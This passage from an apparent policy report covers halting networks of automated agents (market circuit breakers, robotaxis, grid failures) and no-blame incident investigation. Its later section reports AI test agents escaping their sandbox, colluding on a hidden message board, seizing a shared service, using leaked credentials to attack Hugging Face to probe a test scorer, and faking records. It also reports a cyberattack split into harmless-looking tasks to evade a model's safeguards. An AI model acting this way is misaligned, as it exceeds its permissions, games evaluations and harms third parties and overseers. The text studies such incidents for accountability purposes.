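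CME maintained that its markets had worked properly. The fund's program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts when prices hit their low, and it sold the rest as they recovered. It is therefore hard to argue that the program was enough to cause the fall by itself.

In April 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with 22 criminal counts. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders think many people want to sell. The CFTC alleged that his orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the E-Mini for about two hours on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in prison and a year of home confinement.

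Navinder Sarao's guilty plea established that he broke the law, but not that he caused the 2010 flash crash. He switched off his program at 2:40 p.m., five minutes before prices reached their low. The regulators' 2010 report did not blame a manipulator, and in 2017 Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin concluded that his spoofing was unlikely to have caused the crash. The spoofing may still have made the market more fragile. CME's automatic pause responded only to the price, so it worked without anyone having to determine what caused the crash.

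### Price bands, market-wide halts and brokers' checks

The circuit breaker of 1988 did nothing during the flash crash. By 2010 it required a fall of 10% in the Dow Jones index, which fell just over 9% at its worst. Regulators later lowered the limits and based them on the S&P 500. Stake's *Wall St circuit breaker trading halts* lists the current levels, which apply to falls from the previous day's close:

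| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | All US share trading stops for at least 15 minutes, if it is before 3:25 pm |
| 13% | The same again |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

Benjamin Connault of the stock exchange IEX notes that the market-wide circuit breaker had operated only once before 2020, in 1997. The 7% limit stopped trading four times in March 2020, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020).

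The distance between the limits matters too. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. Share prices reached both limits on the first day and again three days later, when the market was open for less than half an hour. With the second limit so close, anyone who wanted to sell had a reason to do so as soon as trading resumed. Regulators dropped the rule after four days.

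US exchanges now use price bands for individual shares, as Gerig and Murphy (2016) describe in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*. For a large company's share, the band extends 5% either side of a reference price, normally the share's average price over the last five minutes. If the reference price is $100, nobody may trade the share below $95 or above $105. If the lowest asking price falls to $95, buyers have 15 seconds to take all the shares on offer at that price. If they don't, every exchange stops trading the share for at least five minutes.

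The reference price moves only when the five-minute average is at least 1% away from it. If the average falls to $98, the band becomes $93.10 to $102.90. Price bands therefore stop sudden moves and let gradual ones through. A share that fell steadily by 4% every five minutes would lose about 39% in an hour without setting off a pause.

Brokers make a third kind of check. Under a rule the SEC adopted in November 2010, a broker with direct access to an exchange must block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes in price or size. The first firm the SEC penalised under this rule was Knight Capital, whose faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes in August 2012 and cost the firm over $460 million. A broker's check is well suited to catching a faulty component like Knight's software, but it can't detect when reasonable orders from a hundred brokers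 add up to something harmful.

The exchanges run the system of price bands jointly, but the SEC must approve any changes, and it rejected one in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2024). *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made the system permanent and reviews six years of trials. In the trials, exchanges had to cancel trades less often, and when a share reached its limit, trading returned to normal within five seconds over 90% of the time. One analysis found more pauses and cancelled trades among smaller shares, but it used data from before the exchanges corrected a fault in the reference prices. The exchanges must now publish quarterly statistics and an annual review, which is a good model for any network with a circuit breaker.

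### When the halts caused trouble

On Monday 24 August 2015, after steep falls in Asian markets, price bands halted trading 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Gerig and Murphy counted 302 of 1,569 ETFs among the securities affected. The quarter of ETFs that most closely followed the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to be halted as the quarter that followed it least closely.

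Most of the halts stopped prices from rising. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), at the fund manager BlackRock, counted 773 halts at the upper limit and 505 at the lower one. Prices had fallen too far in the first minutes and were recovering. Part of the problem was that NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed most of the ETFs, reopened each one with an auction in which the new price could differ from the last price by only 1%, 2% or 5%, depending on the security's price.

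Suppose an ETF worth $50 had fallen to $40 when trading stopped. With a 2% limit, the auction could reopen it at no more than $40.80. A 5% band around that price would stop it again at $42.84. If buyers were ready to pay the full value at once, the ETF would need three more halts to get back to $50:

| Reopening price | Price at which trading stops again |
|---|---|
| $40.80 | $42.84 |
| $43.70 | $45.88 |
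| $46.80 | $49.14 |
| $50.00 | – |

In a 2015 Federal Register notice, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change*, NYSE Arca conceded that its limits had been too narrow. FA Magazine reported that SEC staff had reached a similar conclusion. The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund managers, argued in *Traders, Start Your Engines* that the halts had worked but exchanges had not coordinated how to reopen. Some sent waiting orders back to brokers, while others held them. Fund managers had an interest in blaming the exchanges rather than the design of ETFs, but the exchanges did later fix the reopening problem. Since 2017, no exchange may resume trading a security until its listing exchange has held an auction, and the range of permitted prices widens each time the auction is extended.

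The market-wide breaker had the opposite problem, because it relied on old data. Many companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange opened late that morning, and the S&P 500 index used Friday's closing prices for them until they did. The index therefore showed a fall of only 5.2%, while the largest ETF that follows it had fallen 7.8%, according to the SEC staff's summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. With current prices, the index might have reached the breaker's 7% limit and halted the whole market. It is unclear whether a halt would have helped, but the people who set the limit had not meant it to depend on which companies had opened.

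### Driverless taxis in a power cut

Stopping a network also does harm when the stopped components are in the way. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo programs its driverless taxis there to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and so many requests arrived at once that the workers fell behind. Cars waited in the road and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening and restarted it the next day.

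Stopping to ask for help is a sensible rule for a single car, but a fleet can block streets even though every car follows its instructions. Suppose, for illustration, that 600 cars each need an answer after every ten minutes of driving, and that the staff can handle 40 requests a minute. At first the cars send 60 a minute, so a queue forms. It stops growing when about 200 cars, a third of the fleet, are standing still, each for about five minutes. Reid and colleagues warn of the same problem with AI agents, whose requests for approval could overwhelm the people overseeing them.

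Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars. It promised to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less hesitation. This should shorten the queue of requests, but cars will also cross more dark junctions without a human check.

The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, looked into the incident, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles discussed emergency plans with Waymo. San Francisco has no power to regulate the cars, so its mayor phoned Waymo and asked it to take them off the road. A California law passed in 2024, which took effect in July 2026, lets local officials send a company a message that marks out an emergency area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. Directing cars away is more useful than ordering them to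 stop, provided that they can move without waiting for a remote worker.

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service similarly stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. News reports put the number at about a hundred, and police gave a system failure as the preliminary cause. If that is right, the Wuhan cars stopped because of a fault in something they shared, whereas Waymo's cars were responding as intended to a single power cut.

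Electricity grids have a similar weakness. During the 2003 blackout, automatic switches disconnected overloaded power lines, in some cases because the overload registered as a short circuit. Each disconnection protected one line but shifted its power onto others, which then overloaded.

### Choosing what to stop, and how

An operator has to decide whether a machine or a person triggers the stop, whether it applies to one component or all of them, and whether it halts activity or slows it down. The choice between a machine and a person depends largely on how quickly events unfold. The E-Mini's half-second drop was too fast for anyone to judge in time, but a person could have dealt with the booksellers' price spiral even after a weekend's delay. A person can recognise a situation that the designers of an automatic rule did not expect, but may also hesitate, particularly if a mistaken halt would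 be expensive.

Stopping a single component is the least disruptive option and works well when one is clearly faulty. Emergent behaviour may have no obvious component to stop, and removing one may leave the rest of the loop running. Slowing the whole network is a useful middle course because it gives people time without stranding anyone. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend that exchanges slow or briefly pause trading when orders become badly unbalanced, then reopen with an auction. The auction makes traders submit prices together instead of racing one another.

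The operator of the machine-parts marketplace could combine these options:

| Trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Average price moves 5% in an hour | Limit every agent to one offer a minute | Software |
| One agent's offers are more than 50% above or below the average | Suspend that agent's new offers | Software, with a staff review within 15 minutes |
| Average price moves 10% in an hour | Stop new deals but complete those already agreed | Duty officer, or software if the officer does not respond within five minutes |

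The percentages are examples, and the operator would need to test them. The operator should also write the restart procedure first, including who may order a restart, what they must check and how prices can return to normal without triggering the same limits.

The cost of a needless stop affects how sensitive the trigger should be. Suppose the operator halts trading at every alarm, one alarm in 37 is real, and halting the real runaway saves buyers $400,000. If each halt costs traders $2,000, the 37 halts cost $74,000 and the policy is clearly worthwhile. If each halt costs $20,000, the total is $740,000 and the policy does more harm than good.

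Whoever decides when to halt the network rarely bears both the harm from halting it and the harm from letting it run. The marketplace loses commission during every halt but bears little of the buyers' loss from a runaway price, so it will tend to set the limit too high. A regulator that gets the blame for disasters but not for lost sales may set it too low. It would help if the marketplace and the regulator agreed on the estimates in advance, with a representative of the buyers present.

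### Authority to halt, and protection for using it

In US markets, the law mostly settles in advance who may stop trading. *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the SEC can suspend trading in one security for 10 days, or on all exchanges for 90 days if the president does not object. It adds that exchanges can suspend the securities they list, and that the CFTC can give orders to futures exchanges in an emergency. Price bands apply without anyone having to make a decision on the day.

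US courts have also held that an exchange is immune from private claims for damages when it acts as a regulator. In *DL Capital v. Nasdaq* (2005), a trading firm sued over how Nasdaq had cancelled trades after halting a share, and a federal appeals court dismissed the claim without considering whether Nasdaq had acted well. This immunity makes it easier for an exchange to halt trading quickly, but it leaves people harmed by a careless halt without compensation.

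A regulator can fill that gap, as happened with the London Metal Exchange. On 8 March 2022 the price of nickel more than doubled in a few hours, to over $100,000 a tonne. The exchange suspended trading and cancelled about $12 billion of that day's deals. The hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street claimed about $472 million for lost profits, but the High Court ruled against them in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2024. But in 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority fined the exchange £9.2 million for inadequate controls before the suspension. Only junior staff had been on duty in the early hours, and they had switched off the price bands.

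### AI agents on several platforms

Suppose the forty firms' agents trade parts on three marketplaces, pay through two payment companies and run on several firms' computers. If one marketplace halts a price spiral, the agents can continue it on the other two. During the 2010 flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange automatically slowed trading in shares whose prices moved sharply, while other exchanges continued at full speed. Regulators later considered whether this had sent orders to markets with fewer buyers. Price bands now apply to every exchange at once, but there is no equivalent for AI agents.

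Each company's authority comes mainly from its own terms of service. These usually let it suspend a customer who breaks the rules, but may not clearly let it suspend forty customers who have broken none. A firm whose agent was halted halfway through a purchase might sue for breach of contract, and its own customers might also have claims. If the three marketplaces halted together, a competition authority might ask whether rivals had agreed to restrict trade. A company that did nothing might face a negligence claim, though it would be hard to prove that a halt by that company alone would have prevented the harm. Courts have hardly begun to deal with such questions. Even an operator's right to refuse an agent is in dispute. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users.

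Existing AI rules on stopping mostly cover single systems. The EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it in a safe state, although this duty does not yet apply. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. San Francisco had this kind of problem with its driverless taxis in 2025.

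One proposal is a joint halt agreement, modelled on stock and futures exchanges, which stop trading together when the S&P 500 falls by 7%. The marketplaces and payment companies would agree on a common measure, a limit, a person who could call a halt and a sequence for restarting. Companies could object that they would be giving rivals the power to interrupt their business. A regulator could approve the agreement and hold the power to call a halt, which would also reduce the competition-law risk. In an open environment, however, some agents would deal through companies that had not signed the agreement.

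Legislators could also give operators a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a company from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. A reasonable version would cover a halt that followed published rules, applied to all agents alike, lasted no more than a fixed time and went to a regulator for review. However, a marketplace might use this protection to shut out a competitor's agents, or become careless about false alarms. Firms that lost money through a needless halt would also have to bear the loss, unless operators paid into a compensation fund.

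In 2025 Alan Chan and colleagues suggested building "rollbacks" into the infrastructure that agents use, so that someone could void an agent's actions after a failure. Rollbacks would reduce the harm from a late halt. Banks already reverse some fraudulent payments. But a supplier may have shipped the bearings by then, or the buyer's agent may have resold them to someone who did nothing wrong. Traders may also stay away from a market in a crisis if they fear that their deals will be voided.

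A more direct approach would require every registered agent to obey a common stop signal. This would work across platforms and need no cooperation between marketplaces. But it would also give attackers a single target, and a false signal could stop thousands of agents mid-task, including some that run deliveries or manage hospital supplies. Each deployer would therefore need to define a safe state for its agent, such as finishing the current payment and starting no new ones. The host of a joint test would need to check what happens when all the agents enter their safe states together.

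## Reporting and investigating an incident with no single cause

Somebody should find out why prices went out of control before the operator of the machine-parts marketplace restarts trading. Each of the forty firms has part of the answer, but a firm that expects a lawsuit has a reason to withhold it. Aviation faced the same problem decades ago and adopted the no-blame investigation, in which investigators look for causes in order to prevent a repeat and leave any finding of fault to others.

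### How aviation investigates

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was designed and built may send representatives, so investigators can draw on the manufacturer's knowledge without letting the manufacturer run the inquiry. Annex 13 also covers serious incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as near misses.

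In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can subpoena documents and witnesses. It invites the airline and the manufacturers to contribute engineers, who work under its direction, but it excludes lawyers and insurers. Federal law bars anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a claim for damages. Injured passengers can still sue, and they can use the facts investigators collected.

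Separating safety investigations from legal proceedings encourages candour, because a pilot who fears prosecution will say less. It also lets investigators recommend changes that nobody had a legal duty to make, whereas a court has nothing more to decide once it finds that no duty was broken. When every component worked as intended, such a recommendation may be the only remedy available.

A no-blame investigation does not give anyone immunity from prosecution. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. Onboard collision-avoidance devices had directed one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, unaware of this, told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed him. German investigators published their no-blame report in 2004. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company of negligent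 homicide.

Flying has become much safer since countries adopted Annex 13 in 1951. Better engines, instruments and training also contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from its no-blame rule.

### Looking for missing constraints

Both collision-avoidance devices worked at Überlingen, so investigators looking for a broken part would have found little and might have looked no further than the controller. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method for such cases called Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). She treats safety as a matter of control. People, machines and rules must enforce constraints on a system's behaviour, and an accident means that a constraint was missing or that nothing enforced it.

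Applied to Überlingen, the main steps look like this:

1. Name the loss and the constraint that should have prevented it. Here, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what information comes back. It includes the pilots, the devices, the controller, his employer and the bodies that write the rules.
3. For each part, ask why its action made sense at the time. The controller was covering two workstations alone while technicians worked on the radar and telephone systems, and he did not know what the devices had told the pilots.
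4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole. International rules did not state clearly enough whether a crew should follow the device or the controller. A near miss over Japan in January 2001 had involved the same conflict.
5. Recommend changes, and give somebody the job of checking that they happen.

The same approach works for the two booksellers on Amazon. Neither pricing program was broken, but nothing capped the price and nobody received a warning when it passed $1 million.

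CAST takes time and depends on people explaining their decisions frankly. It is also easy to think of a constraint after an accident has revealed the need for it, so the analyst must check whether anyone could reasonably have thought of it before. CAST doesn't show how much each flaw contributed, which requires a formal measure of causal share. In an open environment, the diagram may have nobody at the top, although that is a useful finding.

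### Inspectors for driverless cars

Britain plans to apply the aviation approach to driverless cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for the transport secretary to appoint inspectors, who will investigate incidents to reduce the risk of further harm, not to establish blame or liability. They will be able to enter premises, take evidence and require people to provide information, so they will not depend on car companies cooperating voluntarily.

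The government has said it will bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors are unlikely to start work before then. Until then, serious crashes are investigated mainly by the police, who look for offences. There is no comparable inspectorate for incidents involving AI agents.

### Who must report what

An investigator can't start until somebody reports an incident. The main reporting duties for AI systems and driverless cars each cover a particular kind of company and harm:

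| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | In practice, December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
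| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Broadly the same as California | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| US federal order on automated driving | Car makers and operators | Crashes | 5 days for serious ones | 2021 |

These categories can easily miss emergent behaviour. The federal order covers crashes, for example, so it would not apply if a hundred driverless taxis blocked a city's streets without hitting anything.

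The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Until those rules apply, Article 73 covers almost no systems.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on Article 73 in September 2025. The draft assumes that one system is at fault and, as Fernández Ashman and colleagues pointed out, treats each incident as a single occurrence. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a state-linked group had used its model Claude for a large cyberattack by dividing the work into tasks that each looked harmless. None of these tasks would clearly have been reportable on its own.

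The criticism is sound, but part of the problem lies in the Act, which guidelines can interpret but not change. Article 73 requires a provider to report once it has established a causal link between its own system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a price spiral in the machine-parts marketplace, forty providers could each sincerely doubt that their agent was the cause, and none would report. But the Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system "indirectly" leads to. Guidelines could therefore tell providers to report when their system may have contributed to a combined effect. They could also let one report from the network operator cover all forty providers.

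California and New York differ mainly in how quickly developers must report. A developer that discovered a reportable incident on 20 July would have to report it by 23 July in New York and by 4 August in California. California can impose fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York can impose up to $3 million for repeated violations. California must also provide a way for members of the public to report incidents, which Fernández Ashman and colleagues found missing from the EU draft. Neither law creates a body like the NTSB to investigate reported incidents.

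Both states also set a high threshold for reporting. Most of California's categories require a death, an injury or a link to "catastrophic risk", which means the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This excludes serious incidents during testing and training that pose no imminent danger of catastrophe (Whitford, 2026, *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*), although an airline would have to report the equivalent near miss.

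### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. A European panel of experts from grid operators and regulators investigated. It chose its leaders from grid operators in Austria and Hungary, which the blackout had not affected. The panel published the facts in October 2025 and its final report in March 2026.

The panel found many interacting causes, most of them connected with high voltage. Power stations help keep voltage within limits by absorbing or supplying reactive power, which flows back and forth on the grid without doing useful work. Late that morning, unstable swings began on the grid. Operators calmed them by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines, but these steps also raised the voltage. Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell,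 they absorbed less and the voltage rose further.

Plants then began to disconnect, which protects them from high voltage, but each disconnection raised the voltage for the rest. The grid collapsed less than half a minute after the first large losses. In Leveson's terms, an important constraint was too loose. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main grid, compared with 420 in most of Europe, so there was little margin before plants disconnected.

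The panel had much less power than the NTSB. Grid operators had to cooperate with it, but it could not compel power plant owners to do so. Some of the owners' data came late, with gaps or not at all, and the panel could not establish why certain plants had disconnected.

The panel also declined to assign responsibility. Spain's government had already published its own report in June 2025, criticising the grid operator for scheduling too few plants that could control voltage, and some generating companies for not controlling it as the rules required. The grid operator and the companies blamed each other. The panel's report could not settle that argument, but it gave everyone a detailed common account of events from people who worked for neither side.

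The panel's independence can still fairly be questioned because the association that convened it represents Europe's grid operators, including Spain's. The panel had members from regulators and leaders from unaffected countries, which reduced the conflict of interest but did not remove it.

### Who noticed OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Agents in the test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They got past the controls by exploiting weaknesses in shared software and using login details that others had left exposed.

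OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, shows that several of its staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier. Its account and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give this sequence:

| Date | What somebody noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Agents were still using a message board in late June |
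| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a shared software service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| Before 16 July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion | It removed the intruder and reported the attack to law enforcement |
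| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity in its own network | OpenAI began to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored | Hugging Face recognised two of them from the attack |

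The most serious part of the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI took another week to discover that its own agents were behind it. OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence, and they made the connection by comparing records. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server, which strengthened the link.

It would be unfair to judge the on-call staff of 27 June by what happened two weeks later, because they were watching a hacking test, in which strange network activity is normal. The failure on 5 July is harder to excuse, because responders had found that agents controlled a service they were only supposed to use. OpenAI says that leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not then appreciate the importance of the message board. A CAST analyst would ask why the observations of 26 May and 27 June had not reached those leaders. OpenAI concedes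 that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 actions by the attackers and wanted to use AI models to help reconstruct them. Safety filters on commercial models blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator's evidence from an attacker's request. The company instead ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. It now advises others to have a suitable model ready before an incident, which seems sensible for any network operator that may need to analyse an attack.

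Hugging Face was at first more forthcoming than OpenAI. Forlini (2026) contrasted their disclosures on 29 July in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI later published a 37-page report, but it still omitted the exact prompt the agents had received, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

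### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI also invited two outside organisations to investigate: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

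The inquiry found that the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers, as earlier accounts had held. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had used the permitted method. OpenAI had apparently not switched on any such check.

This behaviour depended on the group. Some agents ran experiments that would inform the others but were likely to make them fail their own tasks. One agent issued about a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues concluded that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved as much alone.

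OpenAI set limits on the investigation. It agreed to seven questions, on matters such as which models took part, what they did and whether they tried to hide it. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. The investigators could not examine the earlier incidents, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, its safeguards or its response. They also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

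The investigators got better access to records because they complained. OpenAI at first provided about 285 agents' records, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted shortcomings in the data in two drafts, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check this set for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. Any investigator who receives records from an interested party could use the same check.

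The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise it. This used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The model produced over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They found no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out.

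The agents had faked entries in about 7% of their records, in what appeared to be small tests. An inquiry of this kind should use at least one model that took no part in the incident, and check its conclusions against records the agents could not alter.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the private report contained more than 100. The investigators stated that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR accepted no payment. Wijk and colleagues stood by their findings, but disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

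Compared with the other inquiries, this one gave the investigators unusually little control:

| | NTSB air-crash inquiry | Iberian blackout panel | Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | The board | The panel, under EU rules | OpenAI, by agreement |
| Can it compel evidence? | Yes | Not from plant owners | No |
| How long does it take? | Often a year or more | About ten months | Six days on site, within three weeks |
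| Who controls the published text? | The board | The panel | The investigators, but OpenAI could redact |

### Many causes, one company

The Hugging Face attack had several separate causes. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs could not be broken into by the permitted route, and this pushed agents to look for other ways to pass. OpenAI had trained the internal model to persist and to work with other agents. Another company had written the shared software, which had flaws that nobody knew about, and strangers had left login details online. Any one of these might have done little harm alone.

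Accountability was concentrated in OpenAI, which trained the models, set the tasks, ran the shared service and employed the people who received the alerts. It was the maker, the deployer and the network operator, an example of singular governance. In the Iberian blackout, by contrast, the grid operator and dozens of plant owners each controlled only part of what went wrong. Investigators of the OpenAI incident may struggle to rank the causes, but they know which organisation should explain them.

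Individual agents misbehaved, so this was also not a pure case of emergent behaviour in which every component did its job. The agents had instructions to use only the permitted route, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Acting as a group made their misconduct far more effective.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face as several "civilizations", and critics replied that such language drew attention away from OpenAI's weak security. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, accepted their point but thought the metaphor helped non-specialists understand what had happened. An investigator can describe the agents' cooperation in as much detail as the evidence allows if the report also examines the company that ran them. In this case, OpenAI had placed most of its own conduct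 out of scope.

### Should outside access be compulsory?

Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that no law required OpenAI to publish so much detail, and that it let outside researchers in voluntarily. Another company could refuse to do either. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, whom Kahn cites, compared the inquiry to an air-crash investigation limited in scope by the aircraft's manufacturer, which the public would not tolerate. Kahn wants a regulator that can investigate and can compel AI companies to hand over evidence. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) asks Congress to investigate and to consider stronger statutory safeguards.

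METR made its own proposals on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would interview staff, run the models involved and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. It had already documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

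By that standard, the Hugging Face inquiry was a useful first report. It established what the agents did but could not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, and knowing that matters most for preventing a repeat.

There are reasonable arguments for the voluntary approach. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, gave them over a thousand unredacted records and let them speak to nine researchers in some depth. The investigators published within seven weeks of the attack and called the exercise an excellent precedent. A company facing a compulsory inquiry might send lawyers instead of engineers and write less down. Full disclosure could also reveal trade secrets or teach others how to repeat the attack.

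Compulsory powers can probably work alongside confidentiality, as they do in aviation. Air accident investigators can demand a cockpit recording without having to publish all of it, and manufacturers still contribute expertise. A stronger objection is that few people outside AI companies could lead such an inquiry. Even METR and Redwood needed help from OpenAI's staff to understand the data. A new investigating body would have to hire specialists and perhaps borrow engineers from competing companies, under rules as strict as the NTSB's.

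Congress can already compel evidence, but it does not run no-blame investigations. *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (midian182) reports that Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to answer 16 questions by 1 October. Senator Richard Blumenthal sent a separate letter with a deadline of 24 September. Such questions may produce facts that a voluntary inquiry missed, and elected politicians have good reason to ask who was at fault. But a company that expects public blame will prepare its answers with that in mind.

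A sensible law would cover serious near misses in testing as well as injuries. It would let investigators set their own scope, interview staff in private and order companies to preserve records. A company could ask to have a trade secret or a dangerous technical detail removed, but somebody independent would decide. Nobody could use the investigators' conclusions in a damages claim, but courts could still obtain the underlying records.

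The forty firms in the machine-parts marketplace do not have to wait for such a law. The operator's terms could require every member to preserve its agent's records after a halt and answer an outside investigator's questions. They could also forbid members from using the investigator's conclusions against one another, but they could not bind a factory that had overpaid for parts and wanted its money back.

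## Dividing causal responsibility among components

Investigators may know exactly what happened and still disagree about how much each component contributed. Determining these contributions is called causal attribution. Several formal tests exist for it, and they can give opposite results for the same event.

Suppose eleven firms each run an AI agent that lends one computer to a shared backup service. The service needs at least six computers, so it fails if six or more agents withdraw. Each agent follows a sensible rule of withdrawing when electricity becomes expensive. One evening the price jumps, all eleven agents withdraw, and the service fails.

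### Four tests of the same failure

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which an agent's action caused the harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. If any one of the eleven agents had stayed, the other ten would still have withdrawn and the service would still have failed, so by this test none of the withdrawals caused the failure.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test in a 1985 article on causation. Under this test, an action is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, a group of conditions that together are enough to produce the outcome. Any six withdrawals are enough to stop the service, but five are not, so each withdrawal is necessary to any set of six that includes it. Every agent's withdrawal belongs to such a set, so all eleven are causes.

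Neither test measures how much each agent contributed. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility for this purpose. The investigator finds the smallest number of other agents, k, whose behaviour would have to change before this agent's own behaviour made the difference:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

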